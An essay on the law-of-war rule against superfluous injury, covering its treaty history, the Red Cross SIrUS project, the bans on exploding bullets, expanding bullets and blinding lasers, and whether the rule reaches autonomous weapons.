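# The superfluous injury rule, past weapon bans and the regulation of autonomous weapons

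## What the superfluous injury rule forbids and how a weapon is tested

The superfluous injury rule, part of the law of armed conflict, forbids weapons and methods of warfare that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It protects combatants as well as civilians. The idea entered treaty law with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of states renounced small exploding projectiles. The rule's present wording is in Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. Lawyers have linked the rule to later bans on expanding bullets (1899) and blinding lasers (1995), and some now ask whether it can also cover weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

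The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to a war may fight it, whoever started it. Combatants are, broadly, the members of a party's armed forces. They may take part in the fighting, and the enemy may attack them unless they are hors de combat (out of the fight through wounds, surrender or capture). The rule of distinction protects civilians by requiring each party to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. This rule does not protect soldiers in the field, and the superfluous injury rule is one of the few that limit what an enemy may do to them.

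Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has not. Customary law, which consists of rules established by general practice accepted as law, binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Sean Watts reports wide agreement that the superfluous injury rule is customary law in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), which also traces the rule's history. According to Boothby's *Differences in the Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts*, the rule applies in civil wars just as it does in wars between states.

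An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sensors pick up signals such as heat, shape, movement or a radar echo, and a match with a generalised "target profile" triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Such a system need not use artificial intelligence. Mines fit the definition, as do some loitering munitions (which wait over an area before striking) and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. In the ICRC's view, the existing rules on weapons apply to all of them.

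### The parts of Article 35(2)

Article 35(2) covers "weapons, projectiles and material and methods of warfare". Means of warfare are the weapons, and methods are how forces use them. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006), written for the Red Cross, interprets both broadly to include lethal and "non-lethal" weapons, weapons against people and against equipment, and the doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement under which troops will use them.

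McClelland (2003), a British Army lawyer whose job was to review land equipment, defines the scope of a weapon review differently. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol* leaves out tactics and rules of engagement, because commanders adapt them to each operation and a reviewer cannot foresee them. It includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but adds directly to a force's offensive capability. A communications system that analyses target data and proposes a target solution would count, while one that only displays the positions of military units would not. The difference between the two readings hardly matters for a rifle bullet, but it matters more where software takes over part of the targeting.

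The words "of a nature to cause" refer to what a weapon does in ordinary use because of how it is built. Almost any weapon can cause needless suffering if its user wants it to. Coupland, in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998), illustrates the point with a modern rifle. Its capacity to deposit up to 2,500 joules of energy in the body follows from its design, while a sniper's decision to aim at the head or a soldier's decision to fire into a crowd is a matter of use. A weapon that fails the test because of its design is unlawful per se, meaning illegal in every use, whereas misuse of an otherwise acceptable weapon makes only that use illegal.

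Calling an injury "superfluous" or "unnecessary" also requires a standard, which the St Petersburg Declaration supplied. Under the Declaration, the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and disabling soldiers is enough for that. Arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, go further than this object requires.

States have never settled how to apply this measure. Lawand reports the Red Cross study of customary law's finding that states generally agree a weapon breaks the rule if it causes suffering with no military purpose. Many states add that it also breaks the rule if the injury is out of proportion to the military advantage, and some also consider whether another weapon could serve the same purpose. The first test is by far the narrowest, because a designer can nearly always name some military purpose.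 Watts notes that at a 1974 conference of government experts, some participants objected to the phrase "unnecessary suffering" because all suffering in war is, in their view, unnecessary.

The balance between injury and advantage resembles the better-known proportionality rule, and McClelland uses the same name for both. But the proportionality rule concerns incidental harm to civilians in a particular attack, while the superfluous injury rule concerns the harm a type of weapon does to the people it hits, including lawful targets.

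### The test applied

A reviewer starts with the weapon's normal or expected use. The state has to establish whether troops will fire the weapon at people or at vehicles, at what range and in what role. Much of this information is in the "concept of use", the document that sets out how a commander should use the weapon. The state does not have to imagine every possible abuse.

The next step is to assess the injury. Lawand lists the expected size of the wound, the likely death rate, any disability or disfigurement specific to the design, and whether a reasonably equipped medical facility could treat the effects. There is plenty of evidence on bullets and shell fragments, but there may be none on a new way of injuring people. In that case, McClelland suggests looking at the studies armed forces do to work out how to protect their own troops from the same technology.

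The reviewer then weighs the injury against the military advantage. Armed forces often model a proposed weapon in a series of computer-simulated battles and compare it with the equipment it would replace, to see how much difference it makes. This gives the lawyer better evidence than the manufacturer's claims. In states that accept it as part of the test, the reviewer also asks whether another available weapon would achieve the same end with less injury. No formula converts pain or disability into units of military advantage, so the outcome remains a judgement on which honest reviewers can differ.

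Weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect are the easiest case. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through its protocols, and Protocol I bans any weapon whose primary effect is to injure with such fragments.

Suppose a grenade is designed to scatter plastic splinters and is normally used against soldiers. The splinters wound much as steel ones do, but surgeons cannot find them on an X-ray, so operations take longer and splinters stay in the body. The advantage of a fragmentation grenade is that it puts soldiers out of action, which happens when the fragments hit them. Making the fragments invisible on an X-ray adds nothing to that advantage. Steel fragments would be just as effective, so the extra suffering serves no purpose.

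The St Petersburg reasoning treats further harm to a man already disabled as useless, so it does not count tying up the enemy's doctors with difficult surgery as a military advantage. If it did, almost any aggravation of a wound would pass the test. The words "primary effect" limit the ban, so it does not cover a munition with some plastic parts, such as a casing that happens to break up, if the munition injures mainly by other means.

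The fragment case is easy because the advantage side of the scale is empty. Most weapons that governments actually want have something on it.

### Design or effect

Lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether the rule depends on the designer's purpose or the weapon's effects. The argument began with the English translation of the Brussels Declaration of 1874, a non-binding text on which later treaties drew. The translation condemned weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". In ordinary English "calculated" suggests intent, and on that reading the rule would not cover a weapon that caused needless suffering by accident.

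The Hague Regulations of 1899 adopted much of the Brussels text, but their English version used "of a nature to cause", which refers to the weapon's inherent qualities. When states revised the Regulations in 1907, the English returned to "calculated to cause". The French text, the only authentic one, did not change between 1899 and 1907. It refers to weapons *propres à causer des maux superflus*, roughly "apt to cause superfluous harms", and does not mention intention. In 1977, Additional Protocol I restored "of a nature to cause" and combined the two English translations of *maux superflus* into "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Watts points out that the United Nations Security Council still used "calculated to cause" in the 1993 statute of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, while the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court used "of a nature to cause".

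On the text alone, the effects reading has the better case, but the resistance to it has a practical basis. Parks (2001), in *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*, observes that nearly every military rifle bullet since 1899 turns sideways in soft tissue, and that most break up at close range. Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, was arguing against a Swiss proposal to judge ammunition by how soon it turns. A test based on the worst effects a bullet can have would rule out the standard ammunition of every army. Boothby, a British air force officer, also prefers design purpose to effects as the basis of any customary rule on expanding bullets, because a bullet may be capable of expanding in some circumstances without being designed to. This is a good argument against counting every possible effect, but a weaker one against counting the effects that a weapon regularly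 has in normal use, which the phrase "of a nature to cause" most naturally describes.

### The SIrUS project

In the late 1990s the Red Cross tried to replace this argument with medical data. Its SIrUS ("superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering") project grew out of a symposium at Montreux in March 1996. *The Effect of Weapons* (Coupland, 1996) analysed the records of 17,068 war wounded. By the time the Red Cross published the project's proposals in September 1997, its database held 26,636 such records. The project combined this hospital register, which misses people who die before reaching hospital, with figures from military publications.

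The plan was to establish what ordinary bullets, bombs and shells do to people, and to treat that as a baseline. Any weapon whose design foreseeably produced effects outside the baseline would count as causing superfluous injury. Coupland set out four criteria, any one of which was enough:

- a disease, an abnormal physical or mental state, a permanent disability or a disfigurement specific to the weapon
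- a death rate above 25% in the field or above 5% in hospital
- "grade 3" wounds, the large wounds in the Red Cross classification
- effects for which medicine has no well recognised and proven treatment

The baseline was close to the thresholds. Among patients who reached hospital within 24 hours of injury, 4.0% of those with fragment wounds and 4.6% of those with bullet wounds died. The bullet figure is based on 124 deaths among 2,706 patients, and its 95% confidence interval, about 3.8% to 5.4%, includes the 5% threshold. The third criterion had a similar problem because it set no percentage, and 9.9% of the patients with bullet wounds had grade 3 wounds.

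Coupland maintained that every weapon states had already prohibited met at least one criterion. This is not obvious for non-detectable fragments. A plastic splinter does not necessarily kill more often or tear a larger hole than a steel one, and only the criterion on treatment seems to cover it.

Doctors welcomed the project, and in October 1998 the World Medical Association asked its national members to endorse the criteria. Governments did not welcome it, and some of their objections concerned the data. The records came from Red Cross hospitals, so most of the wounded were civilians who had not received the first aid that armies give their own troops. The more fundamental legal objection was that the project supplied, in McClelland's words, "only half the equation". Its criteria measured injury but left out military necessity, so they could not show whether an injury was unnecessary.

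The Red Cross had tried to address this point. Its proposals of late 1999 asked states to check whether a weapon caused the listed effects, then to weigh those effects against its military utility and consider whether other lawful means would serve. This was close to the ordinary test, with better medical evidence. The project still failed, perhaps because some governments also objected to the Red Cross's role. Parks, who represented the United States in these talks and opposed the project, described it as an attempt to "wrest responsibility" for judging weapons from governments. The Red Cross dropped the project after a second expert meeting in January 2001.

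Some of its content survived in Lawand's guide, to which Coupland contributed. The guide's health questions closely follow the four criteria, but they omit the numerical thresholds and come with an explicit instruction to weigh the answers against military advantage.

### Who applies the rule

The main safeguard is the weapons review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. "New" means new to that state, so second-hand equipment counts, as does an upgrade that changes what a weapon can do. The reviewer looks first for a specific ban, then applies the general rules, including Article 35(2), and finally considers the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

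Each state reviews its own weapons. The vast majority of states are party to Additional Protocol I, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, but in 2006 Lawand could list only six that had shared the instruments setting up their review procedures with the Red Cross. One was the United States, which is not a party but has reviewed its weapons since 1974. The Protocol's negotiators discussed having an international agency review weapons. McClelland thinks this unworkable, because a proper review reveals what a weapon can and cannot do, and no state will share that information. States seldom publish their findings for the same reason, so outsiders cannot tell how often a review has stopped a weapon. A review can also help defend a weapon against critics, and Parks told an arms industry audience that having a completed one on file was "money in the bank" in such cases.

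Courts have confirmed the rule more readily than they have applied it. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the ban on unnecessary suffering a cardinal principle of the law of armed conflict, and described such suffering as harm beyond what is unavoidable in achieving legitimate military objectives. The court also rejected the argument that nuclear weapons were too new for existing law to cover, but it did not find them illegal in all circumstances. If the general rule could not settle whether the most destructive weapon in existence is legal, it is unlikely to settle the question for many other weapons without a specific treaty.

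The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, can apply the rule even less freely. Its 1998 statute makes it a war crime to use weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, but only if the weapon is already subject to a comprehensive prohibition and states have listed it in an annex to the statute. Lawand reported in 2006 that no annex existed, and Watts reported the same in 2015.

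States have instead added crimes weapon by weapon. In 2010, as Boothby describes, they extended the existing crimes of using poison, poisonous gases and expanding bullets to civil wars. In December 2017 they added biological weapons, blinding lasers and non-detectable fragments, for states that accept the amendment. Neither change created the annex that the court needs before it can convict anyone for breaking the general rule.

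## How the rule led to bans on exploding bullets, expanding bullets and blinding lasers

Besides the ban on non-detectable fragments, three treaties on particular weapons are based mainly on what the weapon does to soldiers. They cover exploding bullets (1868), expanding bullets (1899) and blinding lasers (1995). In all three negotiations, governments talked about humanity while also protecting their military and financial interests.

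### Exploding bullets, 1868

Hunters had used exploding bullets on big game since the 1820s. In 1863 the Russian army introduced one to ignite the powder in enemy ammunition wagons with a single hit. The first version exploded only against hard objects, such as wooden artillery cases, but later ones also exploded in flesh. Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria developed similar bullets. The Russian army issued only ten to each soldier and regulated their use, but the government feared that in the heat of battle soldiers would fire them at people.

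In May 1868 Tsar Alexander II proposed an international rule, and a conference met at St Petersburg that autumn. The St Petersburg Declaration (formally the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*) states that disabling a soldier is enough, and an ordinary bullet already does this. A bullet that explodes inside the body also causes burns and fragment wounds and makes death more likely, but gives the side that fired it no further advantage.

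This reasoning applies only to shots at people. Explosive bullets have an obvious purpose against an ammunition wagon, and Russia wanted to keep that use. The delegates considered banning only bullets sensitive enough to explode in soft targets, or giving explosive bullets only to selected troops, but neither idea was practical. They banned all explosive and incendiary projectiles under 400 grams, whatever the target, which went further than their principle required.

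The 400-gram limit separated bullets from artillery shells, which every army used. Exploding shells do not cause less cruel wounds than exploding bullets, but a shell that bursts among a group can disable several soldiers, while a bullet usually hits one. A shell's explosion therefore serves the purpose the Declaration accepts.

States stopped keeping to the 400-gram limit once aircraft were used in war. In the First World War both sides fired explosive and incendiary bullets at aeroplanes and airships. The Hague Rules of Air Warfare, a 1923 draft that never became a treaty, would have allowed such projectiles by or against aircraft, even for parties to the 1868 Declaration. Many aircraft and anti-aircraft guns now fire 20-millimetre explosive shells that weigh far less than 400 grams, and heavy machine guns fire explosive rounds at vehicles and equipment. The Red Cross study of customary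 law therefore gives a narrower rule, which forbids the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body. The United States disputes even that version. In practice, explosive rounds are now allowed against equipment, which is close to what Russia first wanted.

Britain was the most reluctant participant. Its government thought that wealth and invention made up for its small army, so any limit on military technology would weaken Britain more than its rivals. It accepted the narrow ban once the text made the obligation reciprocal. The Declaration applies only in wars between its parties, and stops applying if a non-party joins either side. It therefore did not protect most people in Asia and Africa.

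Keefer argues in *Explosive Missals* that this clause shows the Declaration's purpose was not really humanitarian. The 1864 Geneva Convention on the wounded had no explicit condition of this kind, and governments that found the injuries intolerable would not have kept the right to inflict them on outsiders. Keefer sees the Declaration as an attempt to stop the next step in a rapid series of changes in small arms. The clause is good evidence of whose suffering mattered to these governments, but weaker evidence that they did not care about the injury at all, because a government may dislike a weapon and still refuse to be the only one without it.

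### Expanding bullets, 1899

In the 1890s British soldiers complained that their new .303 rifle bullet did not stop a determined attacker. It was smaller than earlier bullets and had a hard nickel jacket, so it could pass through the body and leave a narrow wound. In response, the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, made a bullet with a bare lead tip that spread on impact. Factories in Britain made other expanding types. Surgeons who treated the wounds described an ordinary entry hole with a large, irregular cavity of broken bone behind it, and pieces of lead and jacket scattered through the flesh.

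The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the subject of expanding bullets at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The British delegate, Major General Sir John Ardagh, argued that a "civilized" soldier would lie down when hit and wait for a stretcher, while a "fanatical barbarian" would keep charging and might cut off your head. A Russian delegate replied that this distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age.

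The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected that nobody had shown the dum-dum to be needlessly cruel. His objection had some merit, because much of the evidence came from Paul von Bruns, a professor at Tübingen who had fired soft-nosed bullets into animal carcasses, and British critics pointed out that these were not dum-dums. Keefer adds that some other expanding bullets in British arsenals had effects like those of Bruns's bullets, a fact Ardagh avoided mentioning. The Americans wanted a general ban on bullets that cause excessive injury, whatever their design. Other delegates answered that states would never agree on what was excessive, and that a specific description would be harder to evade. Only Britain and the United States voted against the declaration.

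The British foreign ministry, now the FCDO (1907), published the declaration's text when Britain joined. The declaration bans bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those with an incomplete or cut jacket. Like the 1868 text, it applies only in wars between its parties and stops applying if a non-party joins the war.

That clause undermines Ardagh's argument. Britain could have signed and gone on using the bullets in colonial wars, because its opponents there were not parties to the treaty. Keefer concludes that the army wanted them for European wars too, citing Ardagh himself. Ardagh wrote that he would have accepted the restriction, since it left out "savage warfare", but he doubted that the standard bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare". Britain may also have feared that any treaty would bring its colonial practice into disrepute, but Ardagh's explanation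 is hard to dismiss.

The states that wanted limits on arms also had interests. Germany and Austria-Hungary had recently acquired quick-firing artillery, and Russia could hardly afford to match them. Its war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, first suggested a deal with Austria-Hungary to postpone the expense, and this idea grew into Tsar Nicholas II's call for a general conference. Fear of an arms race helps to explain why the conference took place. It explains the bullet ban less well, because Russia had not put expanding bullets on the agenda, and British use of them in Sudan had caused a public outcry. But most of the states that voted for the ban gave up little, since few armies apart from Britain's used the bullets. A Dutch delegate said privately that fully jacketed bullets suited his country's colonial wars better, because they went through stockades.

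Britain joined the declaration in August 1907, after giving up plans to use the bullets. According to the Red Cross study of customary law, the ban binds all states, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States has never joined the declaration and rejects this view. After a review in 2013, the Defense Department maintained that an expanding bullet is unlawful only if it is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. The parties to the International Criminal Court moved some way towards the American position in 2010. They extended the crime of using expanding bullets to civil wars, but recorded their understanding that it covers only someone who uses the bullets to aggravate suffering uselessly.

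Police forces commonly use expanding bullets because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander. Some writers claim a similar exception for soldiers who must stop a suicide bomber at once. This is Ardagh's argument about stopping power without the racial distinction. It has some force under the general rule, because the larger wound has a military purpose if an ordinary bullet would not disable the attacker in time, but a ban on the bullet itself applies even in that case.

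### Blinding lasers, 1995

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina, so even a low-energy beam can destroy part of the retina in a fraction of a second. Binoculars concentrate the beam and make the damage worse. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, reports that the United States spent more than $400 million on laser weapons that could damage eyes in this way. One of them, the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System, could blind people up to a kilometre away.

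Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 it joined Switzerland in asking the International Conference of the Red Cross to declare the use of lasers against people illegal under the superfluous injury rule. Doswald-Beck (1996), a Red Cross lawyer, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states with an interest in the weapons opposed the resolution, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden's proposals at the United Nations General Assembly also failed, probably for the same reasons.

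The Red Cross then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The first surveyed the technology and the law, the second studied the technical and medical effects, and the third compared blindness with other battle injuries. At the last meeting, in April 1991, the experts disagreed about whether the superfluous injury rule already made blinding illegal, but a large majority wanted a treaty. Doswald-Beck found that many officials readily accepted limits that protected civilians but had trouble accepting any limit on harm to soldiers during combat. A laser can be aimed precisely and need not kill, so the usual arguments against a weapon did not help the case for a ban.

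The medical case for banning blinding lasers was that blindness is unlike most wounds. Sight provides an estimated 80–90% of a person's sensory stimulation and helps to organise the other senses. Surgeons probably could not save an eye injured by a laser, and no prosthesis could replace it. About half of wounded soldiers returned to duty within 50 days, but blinded soldiers never did. The experts also expected severe depression among victims and more battle stress among troops facing a silent, invisible weapon. The return-to-duty figure slightly overstates the case because it compares blindness with all wounds, including light ones. Still, few other weapons would so regularly leave survivors with the same permanent disability.

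US Army lawyers reached the opposite conclusion in 1988. They considered blinding more humane than the injuries from comparable weapons, and noted that many ordinary wounds outlast a war. In their view, no rule required a weapon's effects to end with the fighting. In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose a new protocol altogether.

Its position changed within months. The Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser to "injure or dizzy" enemy eyes, which made the threat look less remote. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July. On 1 September Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The day before, the military had signed a $16.8 million contract for the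 Laser Countermeasure System, which the Pentagon cancelled in October.

Humanitarian pressure contributed to the ban on blinding lasers, but so did the weapon's low military value. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers, and one of his officials, Jan Lodal, said that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. A ban also promised to protect American soldiers. The Pentagon believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria wanted to turn commercial lasers into weapons, and the Marine Corps warned that its troops already risked blindness when they pointed binoculars at an enemy.

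### What Protocol IV covers

The Red Cross had proposed a general rule: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone accidentally with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the potential victims should be the greater concern. The compromise, Protocol IV to the CCW, has four main parts:

- Article 1 bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with glasses or contact lenses.
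- Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid causing such blindness with other lasers.
- Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment.
- Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight, with no prospect of recovery.

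Delegations disagreed about what "specifically" meant in the design test. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The United States said that blinding need only be one of the weapon's functions, and the Red Cross persuaded delegates to write this into the text. The article therefore covers weapons designed to blind as their "sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Production remains legal because opponents of a production ban argued that it would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate.

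The exemption for optical equipment is the weakest part of the Protocol. A laser can disable a camera without hurting anyone, but a beam aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck and Peters both conclude that this injury is direct and so falls outside the exemption. A government could still present a weapon as a device against optics, as the Pentagon had done with the Laser Countermeasure System. Parks went further in an Army legal memorandum in November 1995, suggesting that the Protocol had not made it illegal to blind an individual soldier. Perry rejected this reading the following May.

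The Protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. A Red Cross press release reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield. Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties at the end of April 2018, including the United States and China.

The ban on blinding lasers seems to have come before any army had used purpose-built ones on a large scale, but there are reports of earlier laser use against soldiers. *Blinded by the Light* (McCall, 1997) collects reports that Soviet troops turned laser rangefinders on Chinese soldiers in the 1970s and that Iraq did the same to Iranians in the 1980s. It also treats a British naval laser in the 1982 Falklands War as the first clear case of wartime use. That example is doubtful, because a British government letter written in 1983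 and released in 2013 states that the navy deployed the device but did not use it in action. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that in the 1991 Gulf War a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier who was looking through a rangefinder. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States sent two types of laser weapon to the same war but did not use them.

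Accusations since then have mostly concerned temporary injuries outside war. In 2018 the Pentagon said lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, and in 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding sailors. China denied wrongdoing in both cases. Neither incident shows a breach of the Protocol, which bans laser weapons designed to blind permanently.

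### "Better dead than blind"

Protocol IV does not stop a state from building a laser that burns an enemy soldier to death. Charles Dunlap, a former US Air Force lawyer, criticized this result in *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, written for Just Security after the US Navy put a $40 million laser weapon aboard the USS *Ponce*. The Red Cross had argued that blindness leaves a person "virtually unable to work or to function independently". Dunlap found this insulting to the many blind people who do both, and outdated given advances in treatment.

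Dunlap's follow-up in Just Security, *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, extends the objection to other weapons bans. In 1991, American tanks fitted with ploughs buried Iraqi soldiers in their trenches. This was lawful, but using tear gas to drive them out would not have been. Dunlap argues that bans on named weapons stay tied to the science of the time they were written and can force armies to use something deadlier. He would instead judge every weapon by its effects under the general principles of the law.

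Comparing blindness with death is the wrong starting point, partly because a soldier blinded by a laser would not necessarily have died otherwise. Peters points out that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about 25% of the people they hit. If rifles hit 100 soldiers, about 25 die and 75 survive, many of whom recover. If lasers blinded 100 soldiers instead, all might live but none would regain their sight. Which outcome is better depends on how one weighs 25 deaths and the lasting injuries of some survivors against 100 cases of blindness.

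An army might also blind soldiers with a laser and then kill them with conventional weapons, in which case the laser would save nobody. Sam Gardiner, a retired American colonel who advised the Pentagon, described the theory behind "non-lethal" weapons in the Gulf War as stopping the enemy first and then destroying them with conventional arms.

Dunlap's worry about outdated science applies less to this treaty than to the others. The Protocol covers only loss of sight that is uncorrectable and has no prospect of recovery, so the ban would no longer apply to these injuries if doctors learned to repair them. His alternative, relying on general principles, also worked poorly for blinding lasers. Those principles were already in force when the experts of 1991 failed to agree on whether blinding was illegal, and the US Army's lawyers had approved it. Without a specific treaty, each government would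 have gone on judging the legality of its own lasers.

Dunlap is right, though, that the law does not rank weapons by total harm. It allows fatal burns but forbids survivable eye injuries because states singled out one kind of wound that they were willing not to inflict.

### What the three bans have in common

Each ban responds to a physical effect on the body, whether an explosion inside it, a bullet that spreads in it, or permanent loss of sight. The 1868 text defines the projectile by its weight and contents, but the reason for the ban is the wound it causes. None of the three bans restricts who may decide to attack or how they choose a target. A soldier who gives up the forbidden weapon can still shoot the same enemy with an ordinary bullet or shell. Ardagh, who opposed nearly every limit on the agenda in 1899, thought that a ban on a new weapon could last only if it did not change the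 outcome of a war. He thought the 1868 ban had lasted because exploding bullets had never become important to how armies fought.

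## Whether the rule can reach a weapon that chooses its own targets

An autonomous weapon system wounds people with bullets, fragments or blast, like any other weapon. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, concluded that the superfluous injury rule therefore gives no reason to condemn such systems as a class. Autonomy affects how the system finds the target and delivers the munition, but the munition causes the wound. Crootof accepts that someone could build an autonomous weapon that causes excessive injury, but only that particular weapon would be unlawful per se.

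Schmitt and Thurnher, two American military lawyers, had already reached the same conclusion in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They read Article 35(2) as covering a weapon's effect on the person it hits, not the manner of attack. They give the example of an autonomous system carrying a bomb whose fragments surgeons would struggle to find. The combination would be unlawful per se, but by the same reasoning the system would be lawful with an ordinary bomb.

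Crootof also points out that armed forces already use autonomous weapons lawfully and with little criticism. One example is the Israeli Harpy, which loiters over an area and attacks radars. This is good evidence that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as a class, but weaker evidence about those aimed at people, because most of the systems in use attack missiles, radars and ships.

### One gun, three versions

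Suppose an army guards a border with a remotely operated gun that fires ordinary jacketed bullets. A soldier watches the camera feed, picks a target and fires. A reviewer who accepts standard rifle ammunition will have no objection under Article 35(2).

The army then switches the gun to autonomous mode, so that software picks the target and fires. With the same ammunition at the same range, the wound, the chance of death and the prospects for treatment stay the same. The military advantage may grow, because the gun reacts faster, needs fewer staff and keeps working if the enemy jams its communications. The injury is no greater relative to the military advantage, so the answer under Article 35(2) does not change.

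Finally, the army loads expanding bullets. The wounds become larger, and the army now has to show what the larger wounds achieve that ordinary wounds would not. The specific ban on expanding bullets also applies, although the United States disputes that it binds every state. The legal result changes because of the ammunition, and it would be the same if a soldier rather than software fired the gun.

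### Where the software aims

The example assumes that the software aims as the soldier would. If it aims differently, the same bullet can cause different injuries. Coupland treated a sniper's decision to aim at the head as a matter of use, separate from the rifle's design. In an autonomous gun, the aiming point is part of the design, and every gun running the same software shares it.

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Wood bases a direct argument under Article 35(2) on this feature. Wood grants supporters' claims that autonomous weapons will aim better than people, process information faster and take risks that no one could ask of a soldier. Wood argues that a machine that good could put enemy soldiers out of action by shooting them in the legs. Killing them would then be unnecessary, so a system built to kill would cause superfluous injury. Wood adds that if such a gun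 aimed at the most vulnerable parts of the body, it could also kill a far larger share of the people it hit than ordinary weapons do.

Wood concedes that the argument fails if lethal systems bring a real military advantage, and they probably would. A soldier with a shattered knee may still be able to shoot or use a radio, and many wounded soldiers eventually return to duty. Leg wounds can also be fatal, especially where medical help is slow. For states that forbid only suffering with no military purpose, these points defeat the argument. The argument is stronger for states that also ask whether a less harmful weapon would do the same job, but only once an army has a machine that can reliably disable people without killing them.

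The law does not require soldiers to shoot to wound. Wood answers that a robot is a weapon and has to meet the standard for weapons. This is right, but an engineer can change an aiming point without removing the gun's autonomy, so the rule would prohibit only a particular setting, not autonomous weapons in general.

Wood's premises also suggest, although this is an inference, that an army would find expanding bullets harder to justify for a robot sentry than for a soldier. British soldiers wanted the dum-dum because an attacker who kept coming could kill them. An army can replace a robot, so that reason is weaker unless the sentry is protecting people behind it.

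### Methods of warfare and wounded soldiers

Article 35(2) covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. Ulgen, in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, cites a manual on air and missile warfare whose definition of "methods" includes tactics such as high-altitude bombing. Letting software select targets could fit that definition, though Ulgen does not draw this conclusion. But a method breaks the rule only if it is of a nature to cause superfluous injury, so a reviewer would still have to find some additional injury.

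The superfluous injury rule could apply to an autonomous weapon that repeatedly attacks disabled soldiers. Suppose a sentry gun hits a man in the stomach. He falls but keeps moving, and the gun fires again because its software looks for human shapes in motion. The second shot seems to add uselessly to a disabled man's suffering, which is what the St Petersburg Declaration condemned.

Crootof thinks critics would have a stronger legal case if they asked whether a machine can tell active soldiers from wounded ones, rather than soldiers from civilians. An army can send a weapon to a place without civilians, but there will probably be wounded soldiers wherever there is fighting. In *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing for Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, Maya Brehm doubts that programmers can turn "hors de combat" (out of the fight) into something an algorithm can calculate.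 *Killed by Robot or Human* (2025) also gives soldiers hors de combat as an example of people machines are thought unable to judge correctly, at least for now. These works are about whom an army may attack, and the link to superfluous injury is an inference from the 1868 text.

The main reply is that another rule already forbids the second shot. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone hors de combat who commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Shooting such a person is illegal even if death is instant and painless. Article 41 also covers soldiers who surrender unhurt, a case that fits the 1868 wording badly.

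The superfluous injury rule would add something only if it made the gun itself unlawful, rather than the particular attack. That would require evidence that the gun's design causes it to shoot disabled soldiers regularly in normal use. Artillery shells also hit wounded soldiers lying among fit ones, and armies do not treat artillery as inherently unlawful for that reason. The gun is different because it selects the wounded soldier individually, so a design that did this regularly would be hard to defend. As Crootof notes, though, the problem arises only with weapons that target people, so it is no reason to ban a gun that shoots down missiles.

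### Fear

Soldiers might suffer unusual distress if they know that a machine is targeting them. Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons could frighten protesters and discourage free expression, but its argument is based on human rights law, and applying it to soldiers under Article 35(2) is an inference. The inference is plausible because the SIrUS criteria included abnormal mental states specific to a weapon, and the experts on blinding lasers considered battle stress.

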